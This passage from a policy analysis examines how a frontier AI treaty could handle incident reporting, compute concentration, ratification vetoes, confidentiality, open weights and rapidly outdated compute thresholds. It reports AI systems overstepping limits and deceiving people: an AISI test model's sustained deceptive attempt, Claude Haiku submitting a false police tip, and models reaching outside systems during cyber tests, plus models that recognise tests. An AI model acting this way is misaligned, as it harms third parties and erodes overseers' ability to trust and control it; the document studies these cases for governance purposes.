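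Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison of SB 53 and the AI Act by Gomez and colleagues (2026), which found that neither law requires companies to report near misses. Neither law has a way to escalate a case because the harm would be irreversible, or to add up related events that are each too small to report. The 19 actions in the AISI test are a good example of such related events, since most were minor individually but together they formed a sustained attempt to deceive people.

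The argument against reporting near misses is that regulators could receive too many reports to review. Agents run millions of tasks, and many will hit a restriction and try another route. A treaty could require prompt reports of serious attempts against outsiders and only a periodic count of the rest, but it would still need to define "serious". The protocol in the invented example covered any case where a model enters a computer system without permission. Even that rule might miss the AISI incident too, because the maintainer kept the harmful code out.

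### The false police tip

On 18 July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic had told the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, according to *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (Anderson, 2026). The instructions forbade logging in, creating accounts and entering personal data, but did not mention submitting forms. The police website marked the tip as spam, and it never reached the investigators.

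The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reported that Anthropic found the false tip its model had made on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" unacceptable. Anthropic also briefed the White House on this and other cases involving US public bodies, and published a report two days after telling the police. It described the effects as minimal.

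Nobody was hurt, so the tip would not count as a critical safety incident in California. The law might not even cover the model, because Haiku is one of Anthropic's smaller models and outsiders cannot tell whether its training passed 10^26 FLOP. If the law had applied, Anthropic would have had to inform the Office of Emergency Services, but the police would have had no right to be told. The incident rules in the five schemes are written to inform regulators, whereas the Philadelphia police and the Australian government mainly wanted to know what had happened in their own systems.

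Anthropic took 72 days to find the tip and another nine to report it, which the police criticised as a single delay. The Medicare breach followed the same pattern. If Anthropic had reported the tip within 72 hours of finding it, the police would have heard only six days sooner.

Other cases confirm that detection takes longer than disclosure. Anthropic disclosed that, as early as April, its models had reached the systems of outside organisations during cyber tests. It found this only after it began reviewing its records on 23 July, and announced the findings on 30 July, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic later searched 481 million transcripts and found four cases in total, all in tests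 built by the same outside partner, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts*.

AISI needed only about three days, partly through luck. It had no system for monitoring the test as it ran, but its general security monitoring happened to flag the traffic. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, OpenAI wants the state to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for behavior that could get past a third party's security and expose confidential information.

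Companies and AISI disclosed all these incidents, even though the incident rules probably did not require most of the disclosures. That is some evidence that leading developers will report more than the law requires. But these incidents did little damage, and the public knows only about the ones that somebody chose to disclose. Openness about a harmless false tip is weak evidence of what a company would do if a report might lead a government to stop a product launch.

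### Release, training and internal use

Most of these incidents happened in tests or other internal work, so a reporting duty that begins when a company releases a model would have covered them too late or not at all.

Release still triggers the most detailed reports, so a company that never releases a model does not have to write them. Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments before or when it deploys a new frontier model. The EU code requires a company to send the AI Office a longer report, including its reasons for considering the risks acceptable, before it places a model on the European market.

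Few reporting duties begin when a company starts training a model. The AI Act comes closest, requiring a company to notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing the 10^25 FLOP threshold or of knowing that it will. This can give regulators notice before a training run ends. However, the Act excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they are put on the market, so it could fail to cover a model that a company didn't intend to release. In California, a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts to train a large model, but it does not have to announce the run.

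SB 53 goes further than the others on internal use. Every three months, a large developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its own models internally. An earlier draft would have made such assessments public, but lawmakers made them confidential. The summary covers only what the company decided to assess, and it does not replace a list of models in use.

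The Accord's controls should also monitor models during training, but the findings stay inside the company. The US government separately reviews some models before release under a voluntary framework that it has not published (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*).

Suppose Northlight trains a model from January to May, lets its own staff use it from June, and starts selling it in December. If Northlight had to report only at release, Arden's regulator would receive its first report in December, after the model had spent six months writing Northlight's code and running its experiments. A duty modelled on SB 53 would also require confidential risk summaries during those six months. One modelled on the AI Act could require Northlight to tell the regulator during training that it was building a large model, provided that it planned to sell the model. The regulator would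 need all three duties to follow the model from training to release.

### From a company to a treaty body

If a frontier AI treaty required each party to report serious incidents every year, the information would have to pass through several intermediaries before another government could use it.

| Step | What should be passed on | What can be lost or withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Company discovers an incident | Logs and the results of an investigation | Events nobody monitored, deleted logs, near misses |
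| Company reports to national authority | Date, description, cause and harm | Cases the company classes as minor, technical details, internal models |
| National authority reports to treaty secretariat | The national report | Trade secrets, security information, cases the authority never received |
| Secretariat prepares the file for reviewers | All reports in a common form | Confidential annexes, and details that disappear when cases become totals |
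| Reviewers report to the other parties | Findings and questions | Names of companies and models, and criticism that the reviewed state resists |

If each of the five steps passed on 80 percent of the relevant incidents, only about a third would reach the other parties (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33). The 80 percent figure is invented, and real losses would not be random. A dramatic incident already in the newspapers would probably be passed on at every step, but one that embarrassed a host state's leading company, or exposed work for its intelligence services, might be held back at the third step.

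In the United States, incident reports would need an extra step to reach a treaty body, because the federal government would be the party to the treaty but developers report to individual states. Under the California Legislature's text, the Office of Emergency Services or the attorney general "may" pass reports to the federal government after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security, but neither has to. The federal government's report to a treaty body could therefore be honest and still leave out an incident that California knew about.

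A federal reporting rule would solve this, and the states have prepared for one. According to Davis Polk, New York's new office can accept federal laws or guidance as an alternative standard for incident reporting. The EU already has a shorter route because its AI Office is part of the European Commission and the EU can join treaties itself.

Confidentiality is harder to solve, because a useful incident report may explain how a model got past a security system, and a hostile government could learn from it. Companies also have legitimate secrets. A treaty could let reviewers read the full report in a secure room and give the other parties a shorter version. But the reviewers would come from member states, some of them rivals, and a host state might still withhold the sensitive part. California's yearly summary avoids the problem by leaving out identifying details. A treaty body that received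 only such summaries could count incidents but not check whether a particular one was missing.

Victims would need a faster warning route, like those in the nuclear and health agreements. If a Northlight agent broke into a hospital in Corvia, the simplest rule would require Northlight to tell its regulator and the hospital at the same time, so that the warning did not depend on every office in between passing it on.

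Informing the victim would also make the slower reports more reliable. Arden and Corvia could each report the break-in, and the secretariat could compare their accounts, much as the chemical weapons inspectorate compares one country's exports with another's imports. This would work only if Corvia knew the intruder was an AI agent. The Philadelphia police had the false tip in their records from the day Claude sent it, but had no reason to look for it until Anthropic told them.

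## What industry concentration does to a treaty

Most of the reports to a frontier AI treaty body would concern the same few companies. American organisations produced 50 notable AI models in 2025, Chinese ones 30 and South Korean ones 5, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. OpenAI released 19 of these models, Google 12 and Alibaba 11. The count covers more than frontier AI, because "notable" includes widely cited and historically significant models. The frontier is more concentrated. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, combines benchmark results into a single capability score. By that measure, every leading model from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American, and Chinese models trailed by seven months on average.

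Computing capacity is even more concentrated. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that since 2022, 72 percent of it has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. Epoch AI also found that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google alone had about a quarter, roughly the share of the world's CFCs that DuPont once made. Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026).

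Chip production has the fewest companies of all. Epoch AI estimates that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components explorer* notes that only three major suppliers make the fast memory AI chips need.

The Chinese figures are the least certain. Epoch AI's ownership estimate leaves out smuggled chips and the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch estimates the smuggled chips separately, at between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents (chips counted by their speed relative to an Nvidia H100) through 2025. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* used two methods, and both gave a total of about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including chips that China uses remotely. ChinaTalk is confident in that number only to within an order of magnitude.

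*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) points out that a chip's location also doesn't determine who uses it, because cloud companies rent out computing power across borders. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives median estimates for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI that add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents in December 2025, about a third of the world's total. A treaty body that monitored only these developers would miss most of the chips that someone could use for a secret training run.

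### Fewer places to check, fewer people to ask

Belfield compares AI with the nuclear trade. Each of the sensitive goods that nuclear exporters jointly control has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. Inspectors could therefore count chips at a few factories before the chips go to thousands of buyers.

Trade records offer a second check, similar to one used by the chemical weapons inspectorate. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, though differences in how the two customs services record goods might explain some of the gap. Outsiders found the discrepancy without any inspectors, which is encouraging for a treaty secretariat that would receive better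 data. However, it is concerning that so many chips seem to have been diverted despite American export controls and a single dominant manufacturer.

Concentration makes independent expertise scarce. According to Stanford HAI, companies working on their own produced 87 of the 95 notable models in 2025, and universities produced one. A review committee that wanted people with experience of training a frontier model would have to recruit almost entirely from current and former employees of the companies under review. Former employees could be excellent reviewers, but some would still own shares, and their knowledge would quickly go out of date.

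A few large companies can also lobby every party with the same arguments. Something similar happened in the EU in November 2023, when France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for general-purpose models in the AI Act. Mistral AI in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany had lobbied against them. The three governments eventually accepted a compromise that kept some binding duties, but the EU can pass laws by majority vote. At a treaty conference that decided by consensus, any one of the three could have blocked agreement.

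### Who could stop the treaty from taking effect

A treaty's rule on entry into force determines which states can block it by not ratifying. Four existing rules give very different results when applied to AI. Suppose the United States has 72 percent of computing capacity, China 10 percent and all other states together 18 percent.

The simplest rule for entry into force is a count of ratifications, such as the 50 that the climate convention required. This gives no state a veto, but 50 states with no frontier developers could bring the treaty into force without binding anyone who builds the technology.

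To enter into force, the Montreal Protocol on ozone needed eleven ratifications from states with at least two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption of the controlled gases, according to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Article 16*. If an AI treaty applied the same threshold to computing capacity, the United States could block it alone, because all other states together have only 28 percent, while China could not, because the states other than China have 90 percent.

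To enter into force, the Paris Agreement needed 55 parties with at least 55 percent of greenhouse gas emissions, according to UNFCCC's *Landmark Climate Change Agreement to Enter into Force*. No country could block it alone. The Guardian's *Approval of the Paris Agreement* (2016) gives the largest shares as 20.09 percent for China, 17.89 percent for the United States and 7.53 percent for Russia. Together they had 45.51 percent, just over the 45 percent needed to block the agreement. The same rule applied to AI would give the United States a veto, since all other countries together have only 28 percent, far below 55.

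The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, adopted in 1996, is still not in force because all 44 states it names must ratify it first. Reaching Critical Will's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty languishes amidst geopolitical standoffs* lists the nine states whose ratifications are missing: China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. Russia had ratified but revoked its ratification in 2023. An AI treaty with a similar list would give every listed state a veto over its entry into force.

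| Rule | Can the United States block alone? | Can China block alone? | Smallest group that could start the treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 ratifications | No | No | Any 50 states |
| 11 states with two-thirds of capacity | Yes | No | The United States and ten others |
| 55 states with 55 percent of capacity | Yes | No | The United States and 54 others |
| Every named state (here the United States and China) | Yes | Yes | The United States and China |

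If the ratifying states must hold a share *T*, any state whose own share is more than 100 percent minus *T* can block the treaty alone. Under the two-thirds rule, the United States would lose its veto only if its share fell to a third or less. No estimate comes near that, so the American veto doesn't depend on precise data. To gain a veto, China would need more than a third, or about 6.7 million of the world's roughly 20 million H100-equivalents, which is more than twice ChinaTalk's estimate of China's holdings.

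Negotiators could choose *T* to produce the vetoes they wanted. At 20 percent, the treaty would need either the United States or China, because all the other states together have only 18 percent, but neither could block it alone. At 95 percent, both would have a veto. The uncertainty about China's share would then matter a great deal, because by legal ownership China has just over 5 percent, barely enough for a veto, while ChinaTalk's figure would give it about 14 percent.

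They would also have to decide what to count. If they counted production of advanced chips, the treaty could probably never take effect without Taiwan, which is not a UN member and which most states do not recognise as a country.

Somebody then has to supply the figures. The Paris negotiators attached a table of emissions that countries had already reported, and some of the figures were old. The table, in UNFCCC's *Information provided in accordance with paragraph 104 of decision 1/CP.21*, uses data from 2000 for Albania and from 2005 for Afghanistan. Governments have no comparable reports on AI chips, and old data on chips would mislead more than old data on emissions. The American share of new computing capacity was between 60 and 63 percent in each year from 2022 to 2024 and rose to 78 percent in the first half of 2026, according to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investor newsletter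 that draws on Epoch's data.

A host state's weight can also matter after entry into force. Under the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (2018), the 50 percent cut in CFCs applied automatically unless two-thirds of the parties voting, representing at least two-thirds of consumption, decided otherwise. The large consumers could therefore stop the others from cancelling the cut, but could not cancel it alone. An AI treaty could schedule tighter rules in the same way, so that a host state's veto would protect the stricter rule. The host states would have to accept that schedule before they joined.

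A blocked treaty can still be useful. The test-ban treaty's preparatory organisation already runs a worldwide network of monitoring stations, which detected North Korea's nuclear tests. States that wanted a chip register could pay for one in the same way while they waited for the United States. But unlike the stations, which pick up signals that cross borders on their own, a register would need records from the companies.

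### Secrets in a national total

Treaties often protect companies' individual figures by having states report only national totals. This works poorly when a country has only a few producers. Suppose Arden, the invented host state, has two developers, Northlight and one other, and reports that they run 900,000 AI chips in total. The other company can subtract its own 300,000 and learn that Northlight has 600,000. If there were three developers, each could work out only the sum of the other two, although two of them could pool their figures to work out the third's. If Northlight were the only developer, the national total would be its own figure.

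Details of how companies train their models are probably more sensitive than chip numbers. OpenAI has disclosed its electrical capacity, from which Epoch AI estimated that the company used between 1.25 and 2.19 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. But Stanford HAI reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size, training data or training time of several of their most resource-intensive models. A reviewer would want these details to check a declared training run.

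Under the ozone regime, governments can mark the figures they report as confidential, and the secretariat then publishes them only in totals that combine several parties' data. Another party can ask to see the figures if it promises in writing to keep them secret. The protocol's limits also apply to groups of gases, weighted by how much ozone each destroys, so a country with only one factory can show that it complies without publishing how much of each gas that factory made.

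A country can also report its total training computation, but the total doesn't show the size of the largest run, which reviewers most need to know. If Arden reports 10^26 FLOP of training in a year, Northlight may have done one run large enough to reach California's threshold, or 100 runs of 10^24 FLOP each. But if a country with one leading developer reported the size of its largest run, everybody would know whose run it was.

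The chemical weapons regime lets companies be vague about some quantities and restricts who sees the rest. For chemicals that industry uses in large amounts, a plant declares its production as a range, such as 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes. Inspectors sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave the job. During a challenge inspection, the host may cover sensitive equipment and limit sample analysis to checking whether listed chemicals are present.

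Bands that wide would conceal large differences in AI computing capacity. OpenAI, with an estimated 1.7 million H100-equivalents, would fall in a band from 1 to 10 million and could add another million without changing its declaration. Narrower bands would reveal more to competitors as well as reviewers.

Belfield describes another method, in which an auditor sends cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use, but nothing about the work it is doing. This protects trade secrets better than it protects anonymity, since a report on the world's largest AI data centre, in Tennessee, could only be about SpaceX's Colossus 2.

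Giving inspectors full access under a strict duty of secrecy would lose the least information. But the other parties would then have to trust the inspectors' conclusions, which is hard to ask of a government that suspects a rival of hiding a model.

### American control over releases in 2026

Even without a treaty, a host state can decide whether the rest of the world gets a model. In June 2026 an American executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's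 New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that this amounts to licensing in practice.

This is good evidence that the United States could carry out a treaty duty to stop a release, since it used existing law to keep a leading developer's models off the market for 19 days. The case is much weaker evidence that the United States would do so because a treaty body asked. Export controls would also be a poor way to stop a company from using a model internally, because they are designed for technology that goes to foreigners.

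Other governments had no formal say in the withdrawal or return of Anthropic's models, and they couldn't check whether the US government had applied a consistent standard. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information on the testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). A treaty's reviewers would need that framework before almost any other document. The refusal to publish is discouraging, but it doesn't prove that the administration would refuse a treaty body, since it might share the framework confidentially with allies.

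### Open weights

The US government could make Anthropic withdraw its models because they ran on computers that Anthropic or its cloud suppliers controlled. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can download, run and modify the model, and no government can recall every copy. Stanford HAI found that in 2025 unrestricted open weights were the second most common way to release a notable model, after access through a company's own servers.

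Running such a model takes far fewer chips than training it. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B has 235 billion parameters, which take up 235 gigabytes at one byte each and fit in the memory of four 80-gigabyte H100s. Even the strict superintelligence treaties leave groups of up to 16 H100s unmonitored, so they would not detect someone running it on four.

Some open-weight models also took much less computation to train than other models with similar benchmark scores. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in November 2025, took about 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP. xAI's Grok 4, released four months earlier, took roughly 5 × 10^26, or about 120 times as much. The two scored 145 and 147 on Epoch's capability index, with overlapping uncertainty ranges. Benchmarks miss some differences between models, and the estimate for Grok 4 is speculative. But even if that estimate is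 ten times too high, Grok 4 took about 12 times as much computation. The estimate for Kimi K2 Thinking is below both the European and the Californian compute thresholds.

Distillation, which means training a model on another model's output, may explain part of this. An Institute for Progress analysis, summarised in *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026), estimated that a 16-fold American advantage in training computation should produce a lead of about 13 months, and that Chinese developers recovered about half of that lead by distilling American models. If that is right, control over chips gives a host state less control over capabilities than its share of the hardware suggests.

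Concentration would still help a treaty before a model's weights are published, because few organisations can train a model near the frontier and the parties could require them to test it first. Once the weights were public, no company could shut the model down, and perhaps nobody could report how people were using it. If Chinese open-weight models kept trailing by about seven months, a dangerous capability that appeared in a closed American model in January might be freely available by August.

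If states were weighted by computing capacity, the Montreal and Paris rules would let an AI treaty take effect without China, which has only about a tenth of the chips. This is a serious objection to such weighting because Chinese developers publish many of the strongest open-weight models. A treaty without China could cover 90 percent of the world's computing capacity and still fail to contain the capability it was written to control.

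### States without a frontier developer

Chinasa Okolo and Mubarak Raji argue in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* that reliance on foreign models creates a cycle of dependence. Companies in a few countries attract the money and researchers, build models on data that poorly represent other societies, and set standards that others must adopt. The governments of those countries then use the same advantages to dominate negotiations on the rules.

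The case for giving other states a say is partly about fairness, since they bear some of the burden, as Australia did in the Medicare case. The African Union's AI strategy also covers electronic waste, data centres' water use, lost jobs and the erosion of local knowledge. A treaty written by host states could easily cover only cyberattacks and loss of control. The case is also practical, because the treaty would need these other states to report incidents, enforce conditions on sales and keep smuggled chips from passing through their ports.

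Host states could reply that countries with no AI industry would be voting for limits that would barely affect them. A rule with two conditions, like the Paris formula, would partly address this objection. Under that formula, the United States could block an AI treaty but would need 54 other parties to bring one into force. States without developers could therefore refuse as a group to join until the treaty offered them something, although none of them could block it alone.

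It is harder to decide what the treaty should offer. Free access to models would do little for many of the poorest people, since only 27 percent of people in low-income countries use the internet, according to figures that Okolo and Raji cite. Money for networks, training and local computing power would help more. A levy on AI companies' revenue could pay for these, and industry concentration would make it easy to collect.

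It would also make the levy depend on one country. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10 percent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. If all eight paid the same rate, the two American companies would provide about 91 percent of the money, and the US Congress could block that share by refusing to pass the tax.

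## Keeping treaty rules current as AI capabilities change

A levy or a voting formula can stay the same for years, but a technical limit on AI may be out of date before it takes effect. Most of the later agreements under earlier framework conventions took more than a decade to arrive. Drafters therefore need to know how quickly AI is changing and whether governments can change a treaty's numbers without ratifying it again.

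### How fast AI is changing

Epoch AI finds that the top score on its capability index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. Non-reasoning models have improved by 6 points a year.

In November 2026 OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, in which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives several models' pretraining loss on the company's own code. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. Pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. Lower is better, and 0 would mean perfect prediction. GPT-3.5, the basis for the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A recent model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results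 in mathematics. Pachocki expects more "transformative capabilities" between 0.70 and 0.68 but does not know what they will be.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, fitted two straight lines to these scores. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take less than five months at the new rate, compared with nearly three years at the old one, which is about as long as a fairly quick treaty takes to enter into force.

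The new rate is based on less than a year of data from one company. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), an online post, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then benefited from two years of research all at once. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and to a lesser extent to automation. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi) reports Toby Ord's worry that the shape of the curve is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it.

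If gw is right, the fast rate may not last, but a treaty drafted in 2025 to suit the slow rate would still have become a poor fit within months.

### A threshold of 10^26 FLOP after three years

Suppose Arden and its neighbours adopt a treaty that applies to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and it takes three years to enter into force. Suppose also that a dangerous capability needs exactly 10^26 FLOP when the treaty is adopted. If better algorithms and data cut the computation needed by a factor of *g* each year, the capability will need only 10^26/*g*^3 FLOP when the treaty takes effect.

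Estimates of *g* vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2 to 6, from a 2024 study. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* estimates about 6, based on a statistical analysis of benchmark results. A later Epoch AI survey of the evidence, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, gives a best guess of 10, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. The highest of these estimates, about 60, comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which tracks the least computation that any model has needed to reach a given score.

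The table's last column shows how long the training would take, in principle, on 16 H100 chips, the largest group that the superintelligence treaties would leave unmonitored.

| *g* | Basis | Computation needed after three years | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Low end of Epoch AI's range | 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP | 25 years |
| 6 | Epoch AI's statistical estimate | 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP | 11 months |
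| 10 | Epoch AI's best guess | 10^23 FLOP | 10 weeks |
| 60 | MIRI's estimate | 4.6 × 10^20 FLOP | 8 hours |

Even under the lowest estimate, the threshold would be eight times too high on the treaty's first day. Under the middle two estimates, a patient developer could train the model on hardware worth about half a million dollars at 2025 prices.

*g* might not stay high under a treaty. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that much of the measured progress came from a few innovations that improve efficiency more in larger training runs. In one comparison that Epoch AI describes, a modern design was 6.3 times as efficient as an older one at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If that pattern holds, a cap that stopped training runs from growing would also lower *g*, and small secret projects would gain less than large ones. But the experiments stopped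 at 10^18 FLOP, so applying the pattern to frontier models is a big extrapolation.

Epoch AI reports Parker Whitfill's argument that one of its earlier estimates may have been up to nine times too fast, because Epoch assumed that all developers had equally good methods. The published estimates may also be too slow, because they largely leave out improvements in post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model to reason and carry out tasks.

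Extra computation at the time of use lowers the training requirement further. A model can produce many answers and pick the best, or reason for longer. *Beyond Training* (2026) gives the example of a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training if the model answers in one pass, but perhaps only 10^24 if it uses more computation on each question. With *g* at 6, this hundredfold reduction would bring the requirement after three years down to about 4.6 × 10^21 FLOP, below the 10^22 at which even the superintelligence treaties start to require approval. The hundredfold figure is illustrative, not measured, and the extra computation must be repeated with every use. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that if dangerous uses need a great deal of it, they may be feasible only in large data centres that inspectors already monitor.

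Developers can also fine-tune someone else's model, which means training it further on a narrower task. This typically takes less than 1 percent of the computation used in pretraining, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). A threshold that ignored fine-tuning would miss an open-weight model that was harmless until someone retrained it for a dangerous purpose.

The example generously assumes that 10^26 FLOP is the right threshold at the start. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said on 4 December that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 used less training compute than that, including some that advanced the frontier. *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, adds that Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 FLOP since June. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*,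 noted that "most" allows for the strongest models having used more. Even so, a treaty with California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP would have missed some frontier models from the start.

A fixed compute threshold can also cover too many models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that the computation used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. If that growth continued for three years, the largest training runs would be about 125 times as big as today's, and many unremarkable models might exceed 10^26 FLOP.

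### Changing a rule without ratifying it again

Under the ordinary law of treaties, an amendment binds only the states that accept it, which usually requires another round of ratification. Several treaties include procedures that avoid this for technical rules.

The parties to the Montreal Protocol can adopt a decision called an adjustment to tighten the limits on gases that the protocol already controls. The secretariat circulates the proposal at least six months before the parties meet. The parties try to reach consensus, and if they fail, a two-thirds majority can decide, as long as it includes most of the developing countries voting and most of the others. The adjustment binds every party six months after the formal notice, with no right to opt out. In 1990 the parties used this power to turn the 50 percent cut in CFCs into a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date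 forward to 1996 for industrialised countries.

Adjustments cannot add a new gas. When the parties decided to control hydrofluorocarbons, which many companies had substituted for CFCs, they had to negotiate an amendment. They adopted it in October 2016, and it took effect in January 2019, but only for the states that had ratified it.

The shipping convention SOLAS (Safety of Life at Sea) uses tacit acceptance, in which silence counts as agreement. An earlier version required two-thirds of the parties to accept each amendment expressly, and none of the six sets of amendments adopted between 1966 and 1973 ever took effect. Under the 1974 version, the International Maritime Organization circulates a proposal for six months, and two-thirds of the parties voting can then adopt it. Governments then have two years to object, or as little as one if the same majority agrees. The amendment fails if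 more than a third of the parties object, or if the objectors' fleets make up at least half of the world's merchant tonnage. Otherwise it takes effect six months later for every party that has not objected.

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, governments used the shortest period for new rules on ship and port security, which were adopted in December 2002 and took effect in July 2004. They have since let most SOLAS amendments take effect only every four years, so that shipbuilders and crews can plan. AI companies would want similar stability, but four years is longer than the time from the release of ChatGPT to the mathematical results of 2026.

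The Chemical Weapons Convention has a simplified route for technical changes to its lists of chemicals. The head of the OPCW has 60 days to evaluate a proposal, and the Executive Council has another 90 to make a recommendation. If the Council supports the change and no party objects within a further 90 days, the change binds all parties 180 days after they are notified of its approval. If a party objects, the full conference decides, by a two-thirds vote if it cannot reach consensus.

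States first changed the lists this way after attackers used a Novichok nerve agent in Salisbury, England, in 2018. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of such agents that October, and Russia made its own proposal. The conference approved four new entries by consensus in November 2019, and they took effect in June 2020. The process took 20 months, which was quick for a treaty, particularly when Britain had accused one of the parties of the attack. But the convention had been in force for more than 22 years before states updated the lists, although information about Novichok agents had been public since the 1990s.

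States can also let an expert body write treaty updates that take effect unless enough governments object. The World Anti-Doping Agency revises its list of prohibited substances every year. The new list becomes part of UNESCO's convention on doping in sport unless two-thirds of member governments object within 45 days. It takes effect another 45 days later, and a government that rejects it remains bound by the old list.

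The last column below uses Epoch AI's sixfold estimate to show how far the computation needed for a capability would fall while governments changed the rule.

| Procedure | Who can stop a change | Time from proposal to effect | Individual opt-out? | Fall in computation needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone adjustment | More than a third of those voting, or half of either group of countries | At least 12 months | No | 6-fold |
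| SOLAS amendment | More than a third of parties, or half of world tonnage | At least 24 months | Yes | 36-fold |
| Chemical lists | One party can force a conference vote | About 14 months without objections; 20 in 2018–20 | No | 8-fold; 20-fold |
| Anti-doping list | Two-thirds of parties | About 3 months | Yes | 1.6-fold |

Scholefield and colleagues found one treaty proposal that would have parties review the compute threshold at least once a year. They also found a paper in which Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler suggested revising thresholds as often as every couple of months. The ozone procedure could barely keep up with a yearly review. A faster schedule would require delegating revisions. The EU's AI Act and President Biden's order on AI both let an executive body revise the threshold, and a vetoed Californian bill would have done the same.

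A fast procedure can keep the threshold current, but it doesn't help inspectors find the chips. If *g* is 10, an expert body could lower the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP after a year and to 10^24 after two, but inspectors would then have to watch many more developers and much smaller data centres. Barnett concludes that if a single consumer chip were ever enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model, limits on computation would probably become unworkable.

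### What a threshold could measure

An important advantage of computation as a measure is that a developer can estimate it before training starts, and inspectors can compare the estimate with the chips and electricity used. Three other measures are more closely tied to the risks that worry people, or at least become outdated in different ways.

| Measure | When a regulator can know it | What weakens it over time | Who could check it |
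|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation | Before training | Better methods, more computation at use | Inspectors at data centres, cloud companies |
| Spending | Before training, roughly | Falling prices | Financial auditors |
| Perplexity | During training | Gains made after pretraining | Testers with access to the base model and unseen text |
| Evaluated capability | Mostly after training | New dangers, models that recognise tests | Testers with access to the finished model |

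A limit on spending is easy to audit, but it may go out of date as quickly as a limit on computation. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of a given level of benchmark performance has fallen five- to tenfold a year. At those rates, performance that cost $100 million when states signed a treaty would cost $100,000 to $800,000 three years later. This is only a rough guide, because the study measured the price of running models, not training them. A spending limit would also be hard to apply to a military laboratory with a secret budget.

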